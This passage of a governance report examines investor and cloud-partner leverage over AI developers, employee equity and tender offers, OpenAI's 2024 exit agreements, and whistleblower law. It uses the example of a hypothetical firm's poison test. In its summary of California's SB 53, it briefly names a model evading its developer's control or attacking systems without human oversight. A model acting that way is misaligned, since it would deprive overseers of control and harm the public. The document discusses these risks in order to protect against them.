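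Board observers cannot vote, but competition authorities still have reason to worry about them because they read the same papers as directors. A company that reads a rival's plans can match its prices or copy its products, and two rivals that know each other's plans may compete less hard. American law therefore restricts the same person from serving as a director of two competing companies, though it is less settled how far that restriction applies to observers.

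The other reason is that regulators may treat access to the board as evidence of control. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA counted the loss of the observer right among the signs that Microsoft's influence had limits. A large technology company that wants to avoid a merger investigation therefore has a reason to refuse an information right, even if it would use the information responsibly.

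The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports that, according to a spokesperson, Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, and regular meetings with stakeholders would help to "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security". This is a rare example of an AI company promising its investors something about safety. But a company chooses what to present at such meetings, whereas a board observer normally receives whatever the directors receive.

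The NVCA drafters warn that giving a foreign investor an observer seat or important non-public technical information can trigger a national security review. Detailed results from a dangerous-capability test might well count as such information, so an AI company with investors in the Gulf or Asia may have to tell them less than it tells American investors.

### What the cloud companies get

The FTC's staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They could demand internal documents, so they saw terms that outsiders had not. They published their findings in January 2025 but removed the details that would identify most of the companies, so readers can often tell that "at least one" partnership had a term but not which one. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

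At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the AI developer, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. Several restricted the developer's dealings with other cloud providers.

One term that directly affected releases effectively required at least one developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold itself, so it could not launch a new model on its own service first. Suppose Plover wants to offer a new model only through its own website for a month, because its staff can watch for misuse there. Under such a term, it would have to launch on the partner's cloud at the same time or not at all. The partner has no vote on the release, and Plover can still hold the model back from everyone, but it cannot start with the more cautious release on its own website.

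The cloud companies also received a great deal of technical information. Depending on the partnership, they had access to models, source code and training methods, as well as customer numbers and revenue. Some partners placed engineers in each other's teams, and one company called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. One document described such partnerships as a "bridge" until the cloud company's own model could compete.

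Safety results are not among the main categories of information in the FTC report, but that is weak evidence that nobody shared them, because the staff were looking for competition problems. A partner that has the model also needs the developer's safety reports less, because it can test the model itself, which few directors could do. The partner's engineers may therefore know more about a model's dangers than the board that approves its release, yet they have no particular duty to the public to act on that knowledge.

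### When influence does not need votes

British merger law recognises three levels of control. A company may own a controlling interest in another, be able to determine its policy in practice, or be able to influence its policy materially. The Competition and Markets Authority investigated whether Microsoft had moved from the third level to the second in its relationship with OpenAI. After 15 months, it decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but could not determine it.

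Microsoft had influence over OpenAI with almost no formal power. It had invested more than $13 billion, but it appointed no directors and its vetoes were mostly ordinary protections for investors. Its influence came from OpenAI's need for Microsoft's money, computers and agreement to some commercial plans.

The CMA found internal documents showing that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to influence OpenAI's commercial policy. It also found evidence that Microsoft's hold over computing affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with firms that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about a collaboration with another software company that did not go ahead. The CMA removed many details at the companies' request, so readers cannot tell whether Microsoft stopped the collaboration.

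OpenAI also said that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its investor protections as leverage over OpenAI's restructuring. The CMA thought the way Microsoft may have used that right was consistent with a high degree of influence. If Microsoft did use it that way, a veto meant to protect its investment gave it a say in the much larger matter of how OpenAI was restructured. OpenAI had reason to complain because it wanted better terms, and it had earlier told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence, so the internal documents are better evidence than either statement.

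There is also evidence that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was limited. OpenAI decided which models to develop, made a deal with Apple, raised $6.6 billion from outside investors in October 2024, and won permission in January 2025 to buy some of its computing from other suppliers. None of the CMA's published examples concerns a safety test or a delayed release, though Microsoft could presumably have applied the same pressure to those.

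The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* reports that Joel Bamford, who signed the decision, warned against reading it as a "clean bill of health" for competition. By late 2025 Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI's new company, a stake worth about $135 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. The OpenAI Foundation owned slightly less but appoints every director.

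The CMA also examined Anthropic's two main partnerships, with Amazon and Google. In September 2024 it found it had no jurisdiction over the Amazon partnership because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small, so it did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. In November 2024 it concluded that Google had not acquired material influence.

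That conclusion is now old. In early 2025, Google's publicly reported investments in Anthropic totaled $2.55 billion. By the time Anthropic listed in November 2026, Google's 13.4% stake was worth about $188 billion at the offer price, and Google had promised to invest billions more if certain conditions were met. Google's shares don't let it vote in elections, but the CMA's reasoning about Microsoft suggests that a regulator reviewing Google again would consider more than voting rights.

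### The conditions on Anthropic's money and computers

Anthropic's prospectus shows how investors can attach conditions to their funding. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner reports that $20 billion in conditional funding from Google was still available just before the listing, and that Google's purchase of about $10 billion of shares reduced this to $10 billion. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips, and paid half of that at the listing.

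A revenue target can discourage caution even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose Plover's main investor will provide another $50 million if revenue reaches $20 million by the end of December. The poison test results suggest an eight-week delay, which would leave revenue at $18 million. The delay would then cost Plover the $50 million investment as well as $2 million in revenue, and the investor may never learn that there was a safety question.

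Broadcom, another chip company, supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers to lend it money for the rent and bought about $1 billion of its shares at the listing. The loans can reach $42 billion at 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If it borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Deferring the interest makes a cautious pause easier at first, because Anthropic pays out less cash, but a company with growing debts has more reason to release its next model on time.

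Anthropic must pay for some computing capacity whether or not it uses it (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). It spent about $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue. But its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If a delay drove them to a rival, Anthropic would still have to pay much of its computing bill.

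SpaceX has a different kind of leverage over Anthropic, as a supplier of computing capacity. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Because SpaceX owns xAI, a competitor could withdraw $15 billion a year of capacity within three months. Doing so would cost SpaceX the same amount in rent unless it had another customer waiting. Anthropic can also cancel, so this contract binds it less than the fixed commitments do.

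| Partner | Lever | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, over OpenAI (to early 2025) | Money, computing and agreement to some commercial plans | The CMA found it used, on commercial policy |
| Google, over Anthropic | Funding that depends on conditions | No known case |
| Broadcom, over Anthropic | Loans, and its rights if rent goes unpaid | No known case |
| SpaceX, over Anthropic | Cancellation on 90 days' notice | No known case |

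Zinner rightly cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But the first row may differ from the others partly because the CMA read Microsoft's and OpenAI's internal documents, while outsiders know Anthropic's newest contracts mainly from its filings. Such rights can also influence a company without leaving a record, if managers drop a plan because they expect a supplier to object.

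No single filing lists every relationship that could give another company leverage over Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company, but its prospectus does not name Akamai. The omission is probably innocent, since the sum is little more than 1% of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in commitments. Still, investors who want to know who could put pressure on Anthropic also have to read its suppliers' filings.

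### A stake for the government

OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the US government a 5% stake. A 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Ordinary Class A shares would give the government about 3.8% of the general vote there, while non-voting shares would give it none. The government could not elect directors at OpenAI with either kind of share.

Two 2025 deals show how much the terms of a government stake matter. The U.S. government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but agreed to take no board seat or special information rights and to vote with Intel's board on most matters. At U.S. Steel it received a "golden share", which has almost no economic value but lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters. Applied to an AI company, Intel's terms would give the public part of the profits but almost no say over safety. A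 golden share that covered the release of dangerous models would let the government block those releases, but the public would get almost none of the profits.

A government shareholder would have to negotiate separately for information. Freedom-of-information law can require public bodies to publish what they hold, so companies dislike giving secrets to shareholders who might have to release them. For this reason, the NVCA model agreement has optional wording that denies information and inspection rights to some buyers of new shares. Freedom-of-information law has exceptions for trade secrets, but a cautious company might still offer the government shares and withhold its test results.

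Ownership could also weaken the government as a regulator because, like the OpenAI Foundation, it would lose money when it ordered a costly delay. But a government that owned 5% of every laboratory would gain nothing when one took customers from another, so it would have less reason than other investors to want any one of them to win a race.

The government can get safety information without owning shares. In October, the FTC demanded safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it owns no part of either company. A law requiring companies to hand over certain test results before release would do more for safety than a 5% stake, which makes more sense as a way to share the profits.

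### How much to tell investors about safety

The best argument for telling investors more is that some of them own shares in almost every listed company. Suppose releasing a model early would earn an AI company $10 billion but carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cost it $100 billion and other listed companies $2 trillion. A fund that owns 1% of the AI company and nothing else would gain $90 million on average from the release, but a fund that also owns 1% of every other listed company would lose $110 million on average. If the second fund knew about the risk, it would have a financial reason to ask for a delay.

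A large index fund might not ask for information, however. It owns so many companies that it studies few of them closely, and a 1% holding in Anthropic carries less than 1% of the general vote. Information is more useful to an investor whom the company needs for its next funding round, because she can refuse to invest. But she is also more likely than the index fund to want a quick launch.

Sharing raw test results carries serious risks. If 20 investors each have a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 33%. A report on how well a model helps with poisons could help a poisoner. It would also show a rival how capable the model is, and several of the largest investors are rivals. Venture capital funds can pose the same problem, since the NVCA's model agreement expressly allows them to invest in a company's competitors. An investor who learns that a finished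 model is waiting for one more test may also press the company to skip it.

A company can avoid most of these drawbacks by telling investors how its safety process is working and sharing the technical details only with people who can act on them.

| Information | Investors | The board's safety committee |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a release passed its required review, and any delay | After the decision | Before the decision |
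| A model entering someone else's systems | A short notice, once the victim knows | Everything, within hours |
| Skipped tests and unresolved alerts | Totals each quarter | Details each month |
| Results and methods of dangerous-capability tests | No | Yes |

A listed company should publish the information in the investors' column to everyone at once, to avoid selective disclosure. A private company could agree to provide the same information in its investor agreement. The agreement's confidentiality clause could include an exception that lets investors take a safety concern to a regulator.

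The contracts that supply money and computers need changes too, and these changes may matter more than the reports. A clause requiring equal treatment for a partner's cloud should allow a company to release a model in stages for safety reasons. Revenue deadlines should move later by the length of any delay the safety committee orders. Plover's investor would then have to provide the $50 million if revenue reached $20 million by 25 February instead of 31 December. Investors will worry that managers could blame any missed target on a safety delay, so only the committee should be able to extend the deadline, perhaps by no more than six months in total.

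## Designing employee equity and share sales

Plover's main investor had lawyers to negotiate the terms of its $50 million investment. The engineer who ran the poison test has most of her savings in Plover shares, but she received them on a standard form and can sell them only when the company agrees. Her economic right therefore depends on Plover's goodwill, which gives her a reason to keep quiet about the test.

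### How employees earn shares

Young companies pay staff partly in shares because they are short of cash and want people to stay. Employees come to own the promised shares on a schedule, called vesting. In the United States, vesting usually takes four years, and no shares vest before the first anniversary, known as the "cliff".

Suppose Plover promises its engineer 48,000 shares, each worth $20. She receives 12,000 after a year and 1,000 a month from then on. If she leaves after 30 months, she keeps her 30,000 vested shares, worth $600,000, and loses the 18,000 unvested ones, worth $360,000. Employees who resign ordinarily lose their unvested shares but keep their vested ones.

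Many companies grant options instead, which let an employee buy shares later at a price fixed on the day of the grant. An employee who resigns often has only 90 days to use them. If the engineer had options on her 30,000 shares at $5 each, she would need $150,000 to buy them, and she might owe tax on a gain of $450,000 that she could not yet turn into cash. Other companies grant restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once certain conditions are met.

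An employee of Alphabet or Meta can usually sell her shares soon after they vest. In a private company, the share plan normally forbids any sale without the company's consent. Anthropic, while private, treated unapproved transfers as void. In May 2026 it warned eight trading platforms that they had no authority to deal in its shares, according to IG (2026). But in Delaware, a restriction that a company adds after someone has acquired shares binds that person only if she agrees to it (Axios, *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales*, 2026). Most employees agree in advance when they sign the share plan.

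### How a tender offer works

A private company usually lets its staff sell through a tender offer, an organised sale to chosen buyers at a set price. It typically goes as follows:

1. The company finds a buyer, often an existing investor, or decides to buy the shares itself. The two sides negotiate a price, usually close to that of the latest funding round. The employees have no part in this.
2. The board decides who may sell and how much. It may require a minimum length of service, cap each person's sales, and include or leave out former staff.
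3. The company sends out the terms, with some financial information and a description of the risks.
4. Each employee decides how much to offer. If staff offer more than the buyers want, the company reduces the sales, either by the same proportion for everyone or by putting some people first.
5. The buyers pay, and the company approves the transfer of the shares.

Federal rules require the company to keep most offers open for at least 20 business days, to extend them if it changes the price, and to pay promptly. They also forbid fraud. In 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission accused Stiefel Laboratories, a private drug company, of buying shares from its employees for roughly $13,000 to $16,500 each while concealing much higher valuations. GlaxoSmithKline had bought Stiefel in 2009 for more than $68,000 a share.

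When a listed company offers to buy back a class of its shares, it must include every holder of that class and pay them all the same price. Private companies are exempt from this requirement, so they can favour current staff over former staff or exclude particular individuals.

### The main sales

| Date | Company | Amount | Valuation | Who could sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | OpenAI | About $1.5 billion | $157 billion | Current staff up to $10 million each; former staff sure of only $2 million |
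| Spring 2025 | Anthropic | Undisclosed | $61.5 billion | Current and former staff with two years' service, reportedly up to 20% of their holdings and $2 million each |
| June 2025 | xAI | $300 million | $113 billion | Staff |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Current and former staff who had held shares for two years, up to $30 million each |
| December 2025 | SpaceX | Up to $2.6 billion | $800 billion | Staff and other eligible shareholders |
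| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Reportedly up to $6 billion | About $350 billion | Staff |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | $7 billion | $852 billion at the latest valuation | Staff |

*AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out a combined $14 billion by June 2026. OpenAI bought the shares itself in the August sale, according to *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026). Outside investors, including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, were the buyers in the October 2025 sale, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*.

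More than 600 people sold shares in OpenAI's October sale. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* relays a report that about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, so roughly an eighth of the sellers received a third of the money. OpenAI had tripled the cap from $10 million at investors' request. Many sellers had never been able to sell before because they had to hold their shares for two years first.

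OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, but staff offered only about two-thirds of that, Barchart reports. Some had probably reached the cap, and others may have expected the price to rise. An employee who can sell but chooses not to is a willing investor, and a better right to sell would not remove her financial reason to want the next launch on time.

xAI's staff became SpaceX shareholders in February 2026, when SpaceX took over the company and exchanged each xAI share for 0.1433 of its own. SpaceX had unusually strict terms for leavers. TechCrunch reported in 2024 that it could buy back vested shares within six months of an employee's departure, for nothing if it had dismissed her for cause. It could also bar current and former employees from its tender offers for "an act of dishonesty against the company" or for breaking its written policies. A company that decides for itself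 what counts as dishonesty could use such a clause against a critic.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a long termination agreement to sign. In two cases that Kelsey Piper described in Vox, they had seven days to sign it. The agreement released OpenAI from legal claims, contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and prohibited employees from revealing that they had made this promise.

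At the time, OpenAI paid staff in units that carried a claim on its profits. Under the papers, departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Other documents, signed by Sam Altman in April 2023, let the company reduce a former employee's vested units to nothing and gave it wide discretion over who could join a tender offer. Departing employees could therefore lose all their vested units by refusing to sign, or by signing and later criticising OpenAI.

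Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. He expected to lose his units, which made up about 85% of his family's net worth and which The New York Times valued at about $1.7 million. Other departing employees signed and kept their units, but they gave up the right to criticise OpenAI and could not tell anyone why they were silent.

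Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, the same week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's long-term safety team, left the company. Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would never do so because someone refused to sign. He added that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it.

On 22 May Vox published extracts from the documents, including those with Altman's signature. It also quoted a message in which OpenAI warned a departing employee that refusing to sign "could impact your equity". Chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely, so the signature does not prove that Altman knew about the threat. But the message shows that other people at OpenAI did, and that they used it to get signatures.

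OpenAI gave way within a week of the first report:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Leavers could lose vested units if they did not sign | OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units, whether or not people had signed |
| Lifelong promise not to criticise the company | OpenAI removed it from its standard papers and released former staff, except where the promise was mutual |
| Former staff could sell up to $2 million in a tender offer and current staff up to $10 million | The same limit for both, announced in June 2024 |

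Former employees still had to protect trade secrets, and those with mutual agreements remained bound by them. OpenAI applied the same cap on share sales to current and former employees but still gave current employees priority. At the end of 2024, staff had $2 billion of stock eligible for sale, and SoftBank had agreed to buy $1.6 billion. Every eligible current employee could sell up to $10 million, but Fortune (2024) reported that former employees could be sure of selling only $2 million if too many people took part.

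Anthropic also had some promises of this kind in severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them. Severance is extra money for leaving, so an employee who turns it down keeps the shares she has earned. OpenAI's terms were harsher because employees could lose pay they had already earned.

### The cost of a threat that nobody carries out

The threat of cancelling vested units could silence OpenAI employees even if the company never carried it out, and Altman may well be right that it never did. Suppose an employee holds $4 million in vested shares and thinks there is a 10% chance she will lose them if she speaks out. Her expected loss from speaking out is $400,000. Legal protection might make the forfeiture unenforceable, but she would have to be fairly sure of that before relying on it.

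The cost is probably higher than $400,000 for someone whose shares are most of what she owns, because a 10% chance of losing nearly all her savings is worse for her than a certain loss of $400,000. People buy insurance for the same reason.

Excluding her from share sales would be a milder punishment but easier to impose. If shares she cannot sell for several years are worth 30% less to her, a 10% chance of exclusion costs her $120,000. OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested units would not have protected her from this. Companies can also leave a critic out of a sale without announcing a penalty, so an employee may fear exclusion even if no document mentions it.

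### What employee shareholders must be told

American companies normally have to register shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission before they sell them. Rule 701 exempts private companies that issue shares to their own staff as pay. If a company issues more than $10 million of shares under this rule in any 12 months, it must give the employees who receive them:

- a summary of the share plan's main terms;
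- a description of the risks of owning the shares;
- financial statements no more than 180 days old.

Every frontier AI company passes that threshold easily. A company that fails to send the documents in time can lose the exemption for all the shares it issued in the period. But the penalties can be small. In 2018 Credit Karma, a personal finance company, paid $160,000 to settle a case over nearly $14 million of options it had issued without the required disclosures.

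The timing of the disclosure limits its usefulness. The company must give it to option holders before they buy the shares, and generally to recipients of restricted stock units before the grant. An employee who already owns her shares and receives no more has no right under Rule 701 to further accounts. The risks disclosed are also only those of the investment, so Plover would have to mention the poison test only if it mattered to the value of the shares. Even then, a general warning that models may cause harm might be enough.

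Delaware's inspection right could fill part of this gap, but many employees at private companies have given it up by signing option agreements that include a waiver like the one investors sign. Daniel Grove, a shareholder in the e-cigarette maker Juul, had agreed to such waivers when he bought shares through options. He asked for records under California law, and the Delaware Court of Chancery held in 2020 that Delaware law governed. It did not decide whether the waivers were valid, because Grove had not made a request under the Delaware statute.

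People who hold only options or restricted stock units are not shareholders yet, so they have no inspection right to waive. The waiver matters most for former staff. A current employee may learn about a safety problem through their work, but someone who left two years ago with $4 million in shares may know less about Plover than a small outside investor does.

Companies have a reasonable argument for waivers, since they do not want to answer separate demands for records from thousands of employee shareholders, one of whom may now work for a rival. A fair exchange would be for the company to send every employee shareholder, including former staff, its quarterly accounts and the same safety notices investors receive. Neither reveals much to a rival, and the company has to prepare both anyway.

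### Selling after Anthropic's listing

In a lock-up, existing shareholders agree not to sell for a set period after a company lists, usually up to 180 days, so that a flood of shares does not depress the price. Anthropic released its shares from the lock-up in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the number of shares from the final prospectus.

| Earliest date | Shares that holders may sell |
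|---|---|
| First day of trading, 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, held by current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
| 15 December | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Another 303 million |
| 19 January | 353 million |
| 2 February | 353 million |
| Shortly after the results for 2026 | About 1.7 billion |

More shares become eligible for sale after each set of results. According to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, most holders' restrictions end by the middle of May 2027 and the founders' by the middle of November. Both dates could be earlier, depending on when the company publishes its results. The founders may sell a portion of their shares after about 180 days.

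Anthropic's first lock-up release treated current and former staff alike. It could cover at most 10% of their locked-up securities (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market*, 2026). Even so, 315 million shares were worth about $26 billion at the $83 offer price, nearly twice what staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out by June. Many employees must still wait until spring to sell or give away most of their shares (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026).

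Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering itself. That was about 1.4% of each founder's roughly 240 million shares. Together they sold 23,648,646 shares, which is the total that existing holders sold according to Anthropic (2026), so no other holder sold in the offering. At SpaceX's listing earlier in the year, no existing shareholder sold in the offering, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

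An employee who sold on the first day of trading could have received more per share than the founders did, because the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. But the founders had a guaranteed price before the public could trade, as Novaknown stresses. That guarantee was also worth something, since the share price had fallen to $81.91 by 24 November.

The important change for safety is that a lock-up ends on a date the company sets in advance. Unless the company has kept other powers over the shares, an employee who criticises it in January can sell in May on the same terms as everyone else. The company may then be unable to threaten critics with forfeiture or exclusion from share sales.

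The employee then has to worry about the share price instead. If she has $4 million in shares and speaking out makes the price fall by 5%, she loses $200,000, half her expected cost under the threat of forfeiture. Most safety complaints would not move the price of so large a company that much. If she puts the chance of such a fall at one in four, her expected cost is $50,000.

Price changes of this size are also common. On Anthropic's second day of trading, the shares fell 8.5%, to $88.91. No whistleblower was involved, but someone whose holding had been worth $4 million at the offer price lost about $398,000 that day. A fall after a disclosure would also cost the whistleblower's colleagues money, and they might blame her. If 500 of them held as much as she did, they would lose $100 million together.

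If she knows about a serious safety problem that would affect the price, insider-trading law forbids her to sell until the public knows too, so she can't avoid the loss by selling first. But she can schedule regular sales in advance, while she has no such knowledge. Federal rules generally require an ordinary employee to wait 30 days between adopting such a plan and the first sale. If she had already sold three-quarters of her shares, the 5% fall would cost her $50,000 instead of $200,000.

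### Giving shares away

Many of Anthropic's employees, like its founders, have promised part of their shares to charity. How much this helps them accept a costly delay or an awkward disclosure depends on whether the promise is binding and what they want for the charity.

The founders' 80% giving pledge is not binding. The registration statement calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (quoted in Canelakes). Their value also changes with the share price. At the last private price, the founders held about $99 billion in shares, which made the pledge worth nearly $80 billion (Sataua 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At the offer price, the pledge was worth $112 billion. Until the founders hand the shares over, anyone judging their incentives should assume that they still own all of them.

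About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. The company matches shares pledged by longer-serving employees three to one and those pledged by newer employees one to one. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the matches would add roughly $53 billion at $95 a share.

Matching employees' donations can make them more concerned about the share price. If an employee with $4 million in shares pledges half and the company adds $6 million, she keeps $2 million and her chosen charities expect $8 million. A 5% fall in the price then costs her $100,000 and the charities $400,000. If she cares about the charities' money as much as her own, the fall matters to her two and a half times as much as it would have before she pledged. The OpenAI Foundation has the same problem on a larger scale.

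Here too, the remedy is for the charities to sell the shares soon after they receive them. A donation programme could require this, though the lock-up delays sales at Anthropic. The charities would miss out if the price kept rising, which donors who believe in the company may find hard to accept.

### Why companies want to control sales

Private companies have good reasons to restrict share sales. They do not want a rival to buy shares from a former employee, and sales to some foreign buyers would trigger a national security review. A company with too many shareholders can also be required to publish accounts as if it were listed. The general threshold is 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who do not meet the law's tests for experienced or wealthy investors. Staff who received their shares as pay do not count toward the threshold, but people who buy shares from them can.

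Fraud is another concern, because some sellers offer the public a stake in a fund that claims to own Anthropic shares. Axios reports that Anthropic does not let such funds buy its stock, and that some of them rely on private contracts with authorised shareholders, contracts that companies can hardly detect. A buyer may pay high fees for a claim that Anthropic will not recognise.

These reasons justify a say over who buys the shares, but not over which employees may sell to an approved buyer. The main argument for restricting which employees may sell is retention, since staff who can sell everything may retire or start a competitor. This is a real problem, particularly when rivals are recruiting, but a company can address it without power over vested shares, because unvested shares already reward people for staying.

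### Design choices and what they cost

**A company should not be able to withdraw one person's right to sell shares.** Plover could promise that everyone with vested shares may sell 15% of them each year at the price of the latest funding round. If staff held $20 million in vested shares and no investor wanted to buy, Plover would have to find up to $3 million. It would be most likely to owe the full amount in a bad year, when it could least afford to pay. The promise should therefore let the board postpone a sale for everyone, including the founders and directors, but never exclude an individual. The board then could not block a critic's sale without also delaying its own members' sales.

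Current and former staff should be able to sell shares on the same dates, with the same caps and priority. If staff had offered the full $2 billion of shares in OpenAI's sale at the end of 2024 and SoftBank had been the only buyer, cutting every offer by the same proportion would have let everyone sell 80% of what they offered. The company should not be able to take back vested shares unless a court finds that the employee committed fraud or theft. People who leave also need several years, rather than 90 days, to exercise their options. These terms give the company less leverage over people who want to leave, and some of the benefit will go to people who join rivals.

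**Faster vesting.** OpenAI shortened its vesting cliff from a year to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December. The company said it wanted new staff to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any shares. xAI had made a similar change. With no cliff, a Plover engineer who reported a problem in her fifth month and lost her job would leave with 5,000 shares worth $100,000 instead of nothing. Plover would also give shares to people who did the job badly or left after a few weeks.

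**Pay that depends less on the share price** makes most sense for the people who test models and investigate incidents. If Plover paid three such engineers $200,000 a year each in cash instead of shares, it would spend another $600,000 a year. The engineers would miss out if Plover's value rose tenfold, so the best of them might prefer to join a product team. Cash bonuses for a year without incidents would be a mistake, because they would reward staff for not reporting any.

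A company can also give employees votes that do not depend on their ordinary shares. The Class E shares that Anthropic issues to its staff carry no economic rights, so an employee can presumably sell all her ordinary shares and still vote if the trustees and the board's nominating committee disagree over a director. She would then lose no money if the director she supported delayed a launch. At most companies, an employee who sells her shares to become more independent also gives up her votes.

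Equal treatment in share sales is the easiest of these changes to make, and a private company can adopt it before its next tender offer. Plover's board could write it into the share plan and require the consent of affected employees, including former ones, for any later change. OpenAI made its promise in letters and public statements in May 2024, after a scandal. If the term were in the plan, an employee would know her rights before she decided whether to speak out.

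## Protecting employees who report safety problems

Even if Plover promises its engineer that she can sell her shares no matter what she says about the poison test, it can still dismiss her. She has no vote on the release, and she has signed a confidentiality agreement. If she tells the wrong person, Plover may have a lawful reason to fire her even if she is right about the danger. Her legal protection depends on whom she tells, the kind of danger she reports and her job.

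### Whom she can tell

The table lists the people she might go to, starting with the closest, and what protects her if she works in California.

| Recipient | What they can do | What protects the report |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Fix the problem or pass it on | SB 53, if her job covers such risks; otherwise the state's general law, if she suspects a legal violation |
| The safety team | Check the finding and recommend a halt | The same laws, if the person she tells can investigate or correct the problem |
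| The board | Halt the release | Probably the same laws |
| A regulator or the attorney general | Demand documents, investigate, sue | The same laws, and Plover cannot forbid the report by contract |
| An outside evaluator | Test the model independently | Only what Plover has agreed to |
| The press | Tell everyone | Almost nothing |

An employee who finds a safety problem would normally start with her manager, who may be able to fix it the same day without any secrets leaving the company. California law does not require her to tell her manager first, so she could go directly to the attorney general.

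Reports to boards are less certain to be protected at Anthropic and OpenAI. California protects reports to people with authority over the employee and to colleagues who can investigate. Anthropic's trustees fit neither category, and the same may be true of SSC members who don't sit on the board of OpenAI Group. A court might therefore decide that a report to them isn't protected, although they are among the people most likely to act on it. Both companies could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to their employment contracts that protects these reports.

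### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

A covered employee may report that the company has broken the Act, for instance by misleading the public about its safety framework. She may also report a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", even if nobody has broken a law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help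 with a chemical weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to each person who makes a report and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, excluding anyone accused in a given report.

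An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for an immediate injunction and recover her legal fees. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. That standard of proof matters because almost every employer can find some fault in an employee's record.

California's general whistleblower law protects all employees, whatever their job, but only if they reasonably suspect a violation of a law or regulation.

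New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers in much the same way as SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York rely on the state's general labour law. That law is in some ways better than California's, though most frontier AI staff work in California. The New York labour law covers former employees and many independent contractors, and it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety without requiring either a violation or 50 casualties.

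The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in May 2025, would fill several of these gaps nationally. It would cover contractors and former staff. It would also protect people who report security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if that failure is legal. Employees would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if it had not decided within 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back, double back pay with interest, and their legal costs. An engineer on $300,000 a year who was out of work for two years would receive $1.2 million in back pay, plus interest. Companies could not make staff waive these rights or take disputes to private arbitration first.

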